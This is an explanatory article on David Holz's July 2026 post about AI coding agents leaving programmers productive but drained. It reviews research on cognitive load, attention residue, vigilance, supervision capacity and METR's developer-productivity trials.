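# David Holz's July 2026 post on AI coding tools and programmers' mental exhaustion

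## The July 2026 post and the terms needed to read it

In early July 2026, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, published a short post on the social network X about AI coding tools, which write software from instructions in ordinary language. He wrote that his friends felt "extremely productive and also extremely drained" with the latest coding models, the trained AI systems inside these tools. He suspected something was wrong and thought it might also be a big opportunity. He asked whether anyone had strategies for making the experience more enjoyable from day to day.

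Many people replied to the post, and technology sites in Taiwan and France wrote about it. The complaint was already familiar to programmers. In February, Futurism had reported on Siddhant Khare, a programmer who said the quarter in which he shipped the most code of his career was also the one in which he felt most drained.

### Holz and what he wrote

Holz founded Midjourney in 2021. In *David Holz*, a short profile for TIME, Pillay (2025) calls him a serial entrepreneur and says the company became profitable within a year without investors, had a reported income of $300 million by 2024, and had more than 20 million users, most of them on the chat platform Discord. Midjourney makes images and, since 2025, video. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued it, alleging that some of its output infringed the copyright on their characters. Midjourney denies wrongdoing and argues that fair use protects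 both its training process and what its users make.

Holz had no coding product to promote, since his company sells pictures and video, but his friends are a poor sample of programmers in general. The head of an AI company probably knows many people who take up new tools early and use them heavily. Holz described how his friends felt and asked for help, but he did not say how many friends he meant, what they were building, how many hours they worked or how long the drained feeling lasted.

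Holz probably published the post on 6 July 2026, American time. Another user's post quoting it is dated 6 July, and a quotation can't come before its source. TechNews' *Midjourney 創辦人一問，掀開科技圈「AI 疲勞」共同心聲* (2026), a Taiwanese report, dates Holz's post to 7 July, but time zones would explain the difference. Taipei is fifteen hours ahead of California in July, so anything posted in California after nine in the morning on the 6th appears in Taiwan under the 7th.

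### From X into the press

TechNews published its report on 13 July, about a week after the post. The page's web address includes an English headline about new AI coding tools "leaving his friends more productive and extremely drained", so the Taiwanese article is probably based on an English one. Business Insider is the most likely source because it had already interviewed Khare about much the same complaint, though neither the Chinese headline nor the web address names the publication. A page about the post on hyper.ai appears to be a machine summary of press coverage rather than an independent account of what Holz wrote.

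The headlines changed Holz's wording. The English headline in that address still mentions the friends, but "more productive" compares their work with how they worked before, and "leaving" makes the tools the cause. Holz had only reported a feeling. The Chinese headline keeps his question but widens the group to the tech world, saying roughly that a question from Midjourney's founder brings out its shared feeling of "AI fatigue". The French programming site Developpez.com changed the wording most. Its headline, which includes *Les récents outils de codage basés sur l'IA améliorent la productivité*, has Holz explaining that recent AI tools improve programmers' productivity but mentally exhaust many of them. It omits the friends and the question, although the summary underneath quotes the question.

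Holz shared an anecdote about people he knows, though someone who reads only the headlines would take it for a finding about programmers as a profession. The anecdote may well describe many other people too, but the number of articles repeating it isn't evidence of that, because they all trace back to his one post.

### Coding assistants and coding agents

"The latest coding models" could refer to two rather different ways of working.

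A *coding assistant* suggests code or answers questions while the programmer writes the code. The simplest kind is tab completion. The programmer types the beginning of a line, the tool proposes the rest, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Each suggestion is small, and the programmer judges it immediately while still following their own train of thought.

A *coding agent* carries out a multi-step task itself. If a programmer asks for a way to reset forgotten passwords, the agent reads the project's files, edits several of them, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages, tries again, and returns a finished change. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as agents that can write, test and ship software on their own. It describes the developer's part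 as a loop of prompting, watching, reviewing and prompting again. *Supervision* is this work around the agent, from planning the task to checking the result. *Parallel agents* are the several agents a programmer has running at once after starting new ones on other tasks while the first is busy.

One product can offer both an assistant and an agent, and people can feel very differently about the two. In a comment under *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, a reader described using an agent on his employer's large, messy codebase. The agent's reasoning sounded sensible and the code looked good, but he had to redo most of the tasks he had used it for. On the biggest one, the change worked for the case in front of him and broke all the others. He now gives agents only dull, low-risk jobs, though he still loves tab completion and finds it fun. His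 trouble came from how much he had to check. An assistant's bad suggestion is about a line long and appears at the cursor, whereas an agent's mistake can be hidden in a long change that looks finished, and finding it means working out the logic of code he didn't write.

Holz did not say which kind of tool his friends used, but by July 2026 it was most likely agents. In *The Half-Life of Knowing How*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites a finding by JetBrains, which makes programming software, that 68% of professional developers now run agents daily. He also points out that the research people usually quote on AI and developer burnout dates from 2025, when developers were using assistants. If he is right, much of the evidence people bring to Holz's post concerns a different activity from the one his friends were complaining about, so readers need to check what each study's participants were doing.

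### Cognitive load, mental fatigue and burnout

The everyday word "drained" could refer to at least three conditions that researchers distinguish. They differ mainly in how long they last.

*Cognitive load* is the mental processing that a task demands of the person doing it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted a Harvard Business Review article that describes this load in workers who had taken up AI. They worked on several things at once, for instance writing code by hand while an AI produced an alternative version, or reviving long-postponed tasks because the AI could handle them in the background. They constantly switched their attention, often checked the AI's output and accumulated open tasks, even as the work felt productive. Part of that load comes from *context switching*, because a person who moves to another task has to recall where it stood.

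A developer's essay, marvinh.dev's *DDoS'ing the human brain*, describes the same thing with an analogy. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker sends a server so many requests that it can no longer answer the genuine ones. The essay, which sums up the position as "More code, more problems, same brain," compares the developer's mind to that server and AI-written code to the flood of requests.

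High load is no harm in itself. A hard chess game imposes plenty of it, and so does an absorbing afternoon of old-fashioned programming.

*Mental fatigue* is the tiredness that follows sustained mental effort and normally lifts with rest. Willison, for example, said that he often has two or three projects running in parallel and gets a great deal done, but that after an hour or two his mental energy for the day feels almost entirely gone. "For the day" implies that the energy comes back by morning.

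*Burnout* is a lasting, work-related state of exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness that a night's sleep does not relieve. The Thinking Builder's *On AI Fatigue* describes something close to it. A programmer with twelve years' experience wrote it halfway through a thirty-day break from work. He had planned to take the break later in the year but was too tired to wait, and he could not get through a full workday without falling asleep. Evenings and weekends evidently had not cured his exhaustion, which distinguishes it from the tiredness of a hard week. It is less clear whether he also had the detachment that the definition requires. He doesn't call his condition burnout, but thinks he has what some people call AI fatigue.

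*AI fatigue* is an informal name with no agreed measure, and people use it for at least two complaints. The Thinking Builder means tiredness from working with the tools, which he compares to having turned from a composer into a DJ. Communications of the ACM's *AI Fatigue*, an opinion piece in the magazine of the main American society for computing, is about the strain of a field that moves too fast. It opens with its author at a desk one morning, unable to recall the first letter of a password typed almost daily for a year. Before writing about exhaustion, paddo listed what a working developer had reason to track in the first 23 days of August 2026, including model releases on three consecutive days, two long GitHub outages, a pricing change at DeepSeek and much else. Someone could suffer from this second kind of fatigue by trying to follow the news, without ever running an agent.

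People also use "burnout" loosely. In *How I Recognized and Handled AI Burnout*, Ma (2026) describes anxiety and exhaustion that eased after a week in London, time with his family and some changes of habit. That may have been burnout caught early or severe fatigue, and we can't tell which from a blog post. Of the three conditions, Holz's post fits mental fatigue best, because he asked for day-to-day strategies. But he didn't say how long the exhaustion had lasted, so some of his friends could have had something more serious.

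### Two claims in one sentence

Holz's friends felt they were producing more, and they felt exhausted. Either could be true without the other. A programmer might finish twice the work without feeling exhausted, or spend a tiring day steering agents and produce nothing usable.

For the first half, feeling productive is weak evidence of being productive. Willison linked to a post by David Wilson, who listed more than sixteen projects he had started with AI tools and said he hadn't meant to build most of them. Typically he had asked for a quick script to fix a small annoyance. An hour later he had much more than a quick script, but usually the annoyance was still there.

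Other popular measures have a similar weakness. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reports Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that the tool now writes about 90% of its own code. That figure shows how the work is divided between people and the tool, but not how much sooner it was finished or how much of it had to be redone. Khare's record quarter at least allows a comparison with his own past, but the record is for code shipped, and more code is only sometimes more valuable. Good evidence on output would compare similar tasks done with and without the tools, and would include checking and repairs in the time taken.

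The exhaustion is in one way easier to establish, because a person who feels drained is drained, whatever an instrument might show. Its cause is harder to establish, because programmers burned out long before they had AI. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer whose essay on the subject Willison also quoted, wrote that employers, including Google, had burned him out several times, though he thinks AI has made the problem far worse. To show that the tools are the cause, a study has to find that people who use them are more tired than they were before they started using them, or more tired than comparable colleagues who don't.

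"The tools" could exhaust programmers in two ways. Supervising agents might be more tiring per hour than writing code, as Willison's account suggests, since he is spent after an hour or two. Or programmers might be working longer hours. Fortune reports that Yegge blames overwork, finding the tools addictive and arguing that they push developers to take on more than they can sustain. Willison has also met people who lose sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt". Shorter sessions or fewer parallel agents should help if supervision itself is the strain, whereas the remedy for long hours is to stop earlier.

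Working hours also matter to the first half of the claim. The Harvard Business Review article warned that organisations may find it harder to tell real productivity gains from "unsustainable intensity". Suppose a programmer who used to work eight hours a day becomes absorbed in her agents, works twelve, and finishes half as much again. She could reasonably feel both extremely productive and extremely drained, even though her output per hour would be unchanged.

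## 2025 to mid-2026: from writing code to supervising agents

In mid-2025 most programmers who used AI still wrote their own code with help from an assistant. By the time Holz posted a year later, many were supervising agents instead. Agents can produce code far faster than a person can type, which could explain why his friends felt productive. Their work had also changed from writing code to supervising agents, which could explain why they felt drained.

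### Suggestions, whole tasks, several agents

DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and deliver software, asked developers in 2025 how often they used AI in four modes. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists these as code completion, chat about a coding task, broad changes made together with the AI, and an "agent mode" in which the AI works in the background, possibly without direct oversight. The programmer behind marvinh.dev had tried AI tools before the autumn of 2025 but found them distracting because they needed constant correction. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released that autumn, was the first model that fitted into the programmer's daily work.

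Once an agent can work alone for several minutes, its user can start another, and software companies began building products for this. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) describes one called Air, which runs several agents at once and isolates each from the programmer's main copy of the project. Prashanth Chandrasekar, who heads the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, said in a remark published with its annual survey that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents" (Stack Overflow, 2026).

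In June 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that AI had so far taken over a good part of the enjoyable coding and left engineers to review and deploy the results, which he called "not fun at all" (Çıtak, 2025, *OpenAI president says AI is making coding less fun*). He expected AI to take over more and more of the drudgery. Brockman was talking about enjoyment, and people can dislike work that doesn't tire them. But he had a commercial reason to praise the tools, which makes his complaint somewhat more credible.

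A year later, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described a much more advanced stage. He told a Fortune conference in June 2026 that he had written no code by hand for about eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning, and that on some days there were thousands or tens of thousands. He doesn't instruct them one by one. He said that in most Claude Code sessions, another copy of Claude writes the prompts.

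Cherny also said that once Claude Code removed the delay in writing code, code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company then had teams of Claude instances review each proposed change, though a human still gave final approval. After that, the difficulty moved to maintenance and security. Cherny's company sells this way of working, and few others could afford to copy it, so his account describes the extreme case.

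### How many programmers use agents

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work and 14% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts the figures at 59% and 37% in late April 2026, from a much smaller survey of 1,100 people. Agent use surely grew, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The share using no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. It's unlikely that so many programmers gave up AI during that year, so the smaller survey probably reached a somewhat different group.

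JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) is the source of the figure paddo cited, that 68% of professional developers run agents daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly. It set quotas by region and reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products.

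Stack Overflow's daily and weekly users add up to 50% in April, while JetBrains' figure was 90% a few weeks or months later. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Job titles are also unlikely to explain it, since only 40% of the full-stack developers in Stack Overflow's sample used agents daily. The companies probably reached different people and counted different things as agents. JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another", on the developer's own machine or in the cloud. It also sells software for running agents, although its survey found a competitor's product well ahead of its own. Claude Code's share of developers rose from about 3% in the spring of 2025 to 18% in January 2026 and 39% by the summer.

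The newest figures, from October 2026, leave the share of developers using agents uncertain. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users work in coding agents, and that a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with the tools. More than 30,000 people answered, but Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they chose to take part and that Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI use that year. By mid-2026, then, at least half of professional developers probably used agents every week, and perhaps nearly all did.

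Running several agents was less common. In the April survey, 69% of respondents described a single-agent workflow, while 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones. Most respondents (63%) rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. But 85% of those with specialised agents used them daily, compared with 54% of those with one agent. If Holz's friends are early adopters, they probably belong to this minority of heavier users.

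### One agent task from start to finish

To build the password reset feature from the earlier example, the programmer begins by specifying what it should do. The site should email a link that works once and expires after an hour. It should also give the same reply whether or not the address belongs to an account, so that a stranger can't find out who the customers are. This step takes a lot of attention, because most of the design thinking has to happen before any code exists and the agent will fill any gap in the instructions with a guess.

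Then the programmer waits while the agent works. The wait may not be restful, because the agent may stop to ask whether it can run a command or change a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats these approvals as a separate job from code review, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. An agent that asks often keeps interrupting the programmer, while one that seldom asks may build on a wrong assumption, leaving work that someone has to undo later. So the programmer's attention is partly free during the wait, but for an unpredictable length of time.

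When the agent finishes, the programmer reads the change, which probably demands more attention than any other step. The change may touch the login page, the database, the email system and the tests. The programmer has to work out what each edit does, whether it matches the request, and what is missing. Missing code is harder to spot because it doesn't appear on the screen. For example, an old reset link might still work after the customer has changed the password. Earlier research that Wu and colleagues review found that code reviewers struggle most with understanding the change, and that developers sometimes take passing tests as proof that unfamiliar agent-written code is right. Those tests are weaker evidence if the agent wrote them too.

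If something is wrong, the programmer explains the fault and the agent tries again. Programmers often step in because the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they asked for. After each correction, the programmer has to wait and read the code again, and can't safely skip the parts that looked fine before, because the agent may have altered them.

Accepting the change takes a moment, but the programmer has to decide that they have checked it enough and is responsible for any fault found later.

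### Writing the same feature by hand

A programmer who writes the password reset by hand faces the same hard questions, but one at a time. Deciding how long the link should last might take five minutes of thought. The programmer then lays out a form, adds a database field and writes a short email, all routine for an experienced programmer. The next hard question comes perhaps twenty minutes later, and by then the programmer knows the surrounding code well from having just written it.

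marvinh.dev compares this routine part to the footwork of a top tennis player, who no longer has to think about it and can save attention for tactics. Agents are very good at exactly this routine code. When they take it over they remove a lot of tedium, but they may also remove the pauses between decisions.

*Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, a blogger's collection of extracts from 2026 essays, includes two about the demands of supervising agents. Sid Sundharam wrote in May that doing a task manually builds the context a programmer needs for later decisions, whereas supervising an agent means "way more decisions per hour" without that preparation. Elio Struyf wrote in June that an agent, unlike a person, comes back for the next task five minutes later, which left him "no breathing space".

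Some research fits this account. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2025) summarises findings that fatigue impairs tasks needing deliberate control more than automatic ones. If agents take over the automatic work and leave programmers the deliberate work, fatigue should impair the remaining work more. But nobody in these sources measured whether routine coding rests programmers, and coding by hand was already mentally tiring. Starr and Storey also cite a survey of 311 developers, conducted before coding agents existed, in which most reported severe and frequent problems with mental fatigue.

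Colin Brek, another writer in the collection, holds nearly the opposite view to Sundharam. He thinks supervising agents takes far less concentration than programming and leaves people too passive to become absorbed in their work. The two may be describing different parts of the same task, since people can have too little to do while an agent runs and then too much to take in when they read its output.

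### Unfinished tasks and attention residue

Context switching is the most common explanation for the tiredness. A programmer who starts a second task while an agent works on the first has left the first unfinished. In two experiments reported in *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009), people who had to switch tasks before finishing the first one had trouble shifting their attention away from it and did worse on the next.

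This is called *attention residue*, which Leroy, in *Attention Residue*, defines as the part of a person's attention that stays on one task after they have moved on to another. She says it occurs easily when people are interrupted, or when they expect to have to rush the pending work once they return to it.

A programmer running three agents has three unfinished tasks and can't complete any of them by working harder, because the agents are doing the work. Even finishing a task may not free the programmer's attention for the next one. Leroy found that finishing the first task let people switch their attention fully only when they had finished it under time pressure. A programmer who has accepted a large change but still has doubts about it might likewise keep thinking about it, though Leroy did not test this.

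Interruptions add a further burden. *Cognitive aging at work and in daily life* distinguishes them from ordinary task switching because someone who is interrupted has to hold the first task in working memory to return to it, while someone who simply switches tasks may not need to. A programmer is interrupted in this stricter sense if one agent asks for permission while they are halfway through reading another agent's change. *EEG Correlates of Cognitive Dynamics in Task Resumption After Interruptions* cites studies that link interruptions to slower and less accurate work on the interrupted task, and to anxiety and stress.

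This is fairly good evidence that juggling agents makes people work worse. It supports the exhaustion claim less directly, since Leroy measured how well people did on the next task, not how tired they were by evening. Someone who keeps up the same standard despite the residue presumably has to work harder, which could be tiring. Residue also can't explain exhaustion in someone who runs one agent and waits for it.

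### Watching for rare mistakes

Radar led psychologists to study long periods of watching. In 1943 Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how he had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this loss the *vigilance decrement*.

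They disagree about its cause. On the overload view, watching for something hard to detect uses up limited mental resources. As evidence for this, *Neuroergonomics*, a review of brain research on work, reports that blood flow in the brain falls along with the detection rate, but only if people are actively trying to do the task. On the underload view, the task is so monotonous that the mind wanders. Some researchers combine the two views and speak of active fatigue from too much demand and passive fatigue from too little.

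Watching an agent's progress messages scroll past could well cause passive fatigue. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how drivers of partly self-driving cars are likely to stop monitoring and do something else when their vigilance drops. A programmer can similarly start another agent, which relieves the boredom but brings back the mental effort of switching.

It is less clear that reading code counts as vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues reserve that word for low-intensity monitoring in which a critical event is rare, and they call continuous, active processing *sustained attention*. Reviewing a poor agent's work is closer to sustained attention because mistakes are frequent. As agents improve, mistakes become rarer and reviewing becomes more like watching Mackworth's clock. In a May 2026 post that *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* quotes, Simon Willison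 said he no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for important software. He worried that each time a model succeeded without his checking, he would become more likely to trust one at the wrong moment.

The laboratory results may not apply to office work. Hancock argues that experimenters cause the decline in vigilance by making people keep an artificial watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers and military observers show it too, but they also cite a study that found no decline in mammogram reading, where the stakes are high. Rest breaks and control over the pace both help. Programmers' work has real consequences and they can usually stop when they like, so Mackworth's half hour is a poor guide to how long someone can review code.

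### The work that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a broader version of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which mostly means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but operators lose skill without practice, and they get less practice when the machine is more reliable. *Neuroergonomics* notes that automation often reduces a worker's load but can also raise it, because someone has to monitor the automation.

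Brockman's complaint closely fits Bainbridge's description, as does Andrew Diamond's. In a June 2026 essay from the same blogger's collection, Diamond says his skills declined sharply after months of reviewing AI-written code. The comparison with a plant is limited, because an operator may have minutes to prevent an accident, whereas a programmer can usually reject a bad change and leave the software as it was. Cherny's answer is to automate the monitoring too. That reduces how much people have to read, but it leaves the person who gives final approval with even less contact with the code.

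For a programmer, taking over usually means repairing code that another person or an AI wrote. Starr and Storey, who interviewed 27 professional developers about troubleshooting, define it as working out the cause of unexpected behaviour and forming a mental model of it. They consider it an especially draining part of software work because it makes sustained demands on attention and memory.

Programmers know why the code they wrote is there, but code they didn't write is harder to understand without an explanation. In an experiment that Starr and Storey discuss, twelve professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and rated four of them very difficult because parts of the code had no documentation. Starr and Storey take this to mean that the engineers struggled to infer what the original developers had intended. marvinh.dev makes much the same complaint about AI-written code, where the reviewer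 has to work out the "why" from the "what".

Two laboratory studies of GitHub Copilot, with 24 and 20 participants, found that the tool made it easier to start a task but harder to fix the resulting code. Neither study showed that participants ended up more tired, and Starr and Storey say only that fatigue *could* rise if troubleshooting causes it. Both studies also tested Copilot as a coding assistant rather than an agent. Agents produce longer changes, which should make repairs harder, but they have become good at finding and fixing their own bugs. Programmers may now make fewer repairs but find them more tiring, if they are left with the ones the agent couldn't manage.

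### Decision fatigue

Sundharam blames *decision fatigue*, the idea that making many decisions wears down a person's ability to make good ones. It is based on ego depletion, an effect reported in classic laboratory experiments where people who had exerted self-control on one task did worse on another, as if both drew on a single store of willpower.

Two large replication projects, published in 2016 and 2021, each tested that effect in more than twenty laboratories and found it to be close to zero. People may still tire after a day of difficult choices, but the experiments no longer give much reason to think that making decisions itself drains a shared mental resource.

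The vigilance findings don't depend on a general supply of willpower. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that resource theories of vigilance concern specific mental processes. Sundharam may be right that agents force more decisions per hour but wrong about why this is tiring. Each decision could be hard simply because the programmer has to understand unfamiliar code first.

### How many agents one person can handle

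Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple formula for the number one person can manage, which they call *fan-out*. It divides the time a robot can work unattended by the attention it then needs, and adds one:

agents one person can handle = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose, using invented times, that a coding agent works for 16 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the programmer's attention. While it works, the programmer can give 4 minutes each to four other agents, for a total of five agents (16 / 4 + 1 = 5).

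Now suppose the programmer needs 2 extra minutes after each switch to recall what the task was about. Attention time rises to 6 minutes, and the number of agents the programmer can supervise falls to about 3.7. If a faster model then finishes the same work in 8 minutes, the number falls again, to about 2.3.

| Invented case | Unattended time | Attention time | Agents one person can handle | Share of the programmer's time that one agent takes |
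|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 16 min | 4 min | 5 | 20% |
| Switching adds 2 minutes | 16 min | 6 min | about 3.7 | 27% |
| Faster agents as well | 8 min | 6 min | about 2.3 | 43% |

The last column is attention time divided by the length of the whole cycle. Faster agents produce more, but each one also needs attention more often, as Struyf complained. Someone who comfortably supervised three agents could find three impossible after an upgrade, even without changing how they work.

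The formula gives the most agents a person can keep busy, which is more than they can manage comfortably. With five agents in the first case, the programmer spends 4 minutes on each in every 20-minute cycle and has no time left for breaks. Using four agents instead frees 4 minutes per cycle, or 12 minutes an hour.

It also shows that Cherny can't be supervising his agents in the ordinary sense. If each of 300 agents needed one minute of his attention, each would have to run for about five hours between checks. His own explanation, that other copies of Claude do most of the prompting and much of the reviewing, is more plausible.

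The formula treats unattended time and attention time as independent, but an agent that runs for longer usually produces a larger change to review. If a 32-minute run needs 8 minutes of reading, the answer is still five agents. The formula also ignores that agents finish at irregular intervals, so two may need attention at once while a third is waiting for permission. Their changes may conflict, and somebody has to reconcile them. Switching time probably grows with the number of agents, whereas the example fixes it at 2 minutes. Attention time is also unlikely to stay constant through the day, because a tired programmer reads more slowly or checks less, so a number of agents that is manageable in the morning may be too many by late afternoon.

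## 2025 and 2026: whether programmers who feel faster are faster

A programmer who keeps several agents busy sees finished changes arrive all day, which could feel very productive even if the work doesn't get done sooner. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well programmers could judge whether they were working faster, and found that they judged it badly. But the tools in that test are now several generations old, and newer evidence suggests that programmers do get more done, though probably less than they think.

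### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial with 16 programmers. On average, they had contributed for five years to open-source projects with more than a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't improve the result by using AI to produce more code or by splitting one job into several. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an early agent, running Claude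 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been small, but the 20% saving they believed in was well outside that range.

The programmers recorded their own times for each task. They logged longer times with AI, yet still believed afterward that it had saved them time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they could tell a long task from a short one.

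Screen recordings give some idea of why. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, the opposite of what Holz's friends reported a year later. Time may well seem to pass faster when work is easier, although the trial didn't test that.

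Programmers don't always overestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, in which people finished a small standard exercise 56% faster but guessed a gain of about 35%. That result supports METR's (2025) view that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" is a more reliable conclusion than "AI slows down developers", which METR suspected might not be true in general.

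### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. The following February, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explained why METR didn't trust the results. The experiment had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

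The main difficulty was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back certain tasks because they might be assigned by coin flip to do them by hand. One said that working the old way had become like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

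Parallel agents caused a different problem, because some programmers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. They might have given it only fifteen minutes of attention in an hour.

Becker and colleagues think their estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected posts that used the returning programmers' figure to claim METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), explored how much the missing people and tasks might matter. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%, and it rose to about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

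METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), compared two AI models instead of comparing work with and without AI. All participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was narrow and had a clear score, and the pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI. But even Opus 4.6 was much newer than any model in the 2025 trial.

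The 19% slowdown is out of date because agents have improved. It describes experts using assistants and early agents on code they knew thoroughly, and it is no guide to what Holz's friends could do in July 2026. Programmers may have kept misjudging their speed after the slowdown ended, because that error has more to do with people than with tools.

### More code than research

The largest reported gains come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. To *merge* a change is to add it to the project's main code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, worked out what this might mean for research. In his simplest model,

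gain in research output = (gain in code) ^ (share of working time that went on coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code produces about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8), because the other half of the job hasn't sped up.

Even that assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote more lines when they could use AI, and Kwa took 1.83 times as many as a rough central figure. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold gain in code and roughly a doubling of research. He also suspects that people write barely useful code because it has become easy to produce, or because it's fun. METR staff, for instance, have made a web page for viewing long agent runs and a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. His central estimate is still about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues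 disagree with him.

METR later examined Anthropic from inside. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Still, Anthropic's researchers are trying to produce better models, so the rate of model improvement is closer to a measure of useful output than any count of code.

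OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent, gives a similar impression. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. But the estimates only measure the effort needed to reproduce a change, and the change may not have been worth that effort.

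### What companies' records show

Most programmers work on ordinary business software and can't expect Anthropic's results. The largest randomised trials at ordinary employers tested coding assistants with 4,867 developers at three companies and found an average gain of 26%. The gain was concentrated among junior developers, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026) followed three teams at a large consulting firm for about 13 months, before and after they got GitHub Copilot and an internal chatbot. The teams' performance and their own sense of efficiency rose sharply, while the number of changes and lines of code stayed flat. Tomaz and colleagues conclude that each piece of work had become more valuable. They also report better well-being, contrary to the second half of Holz's claim.

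That may be right, but the study had no comparison teams. The programmers also received training and knew researchers were watching, and either could have helped. Ten projects qualified at first, but the researchers dropped some where they expected people to be less willing to take part.

The largest dataset on software delivery is in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. Faros sells software that collects such data. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest people used AI with the two when the most did. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that others can review before someone merges it.

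| What someone might mean by productivity | Change in Faros' data | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 34% more per developer | Tasks may be smaller or matter less |
| Code produced | 16% more merged pull requests per developer, each 51% larger on average | The same feature can take more lines |
| Time in review | 441.5% longer at the median | Time in a queue may count as review |
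| Defects | 54% more bugs per developer, 29% more per pull request | Larger changes have room for more bugs |
| Value to users | No direct figure | |

If the two code figures describe the same teams, each developer changed about 75% more lines (1.16 × 1.51) while finishing 34% more tasks. The tasks may have grown, or the code may have become wordier. Code churn, the ratio of deleted to added lines, rose by 861%. Faros acknowledges that teams may have been either throwing away bad AI code or finally clearing out old code.

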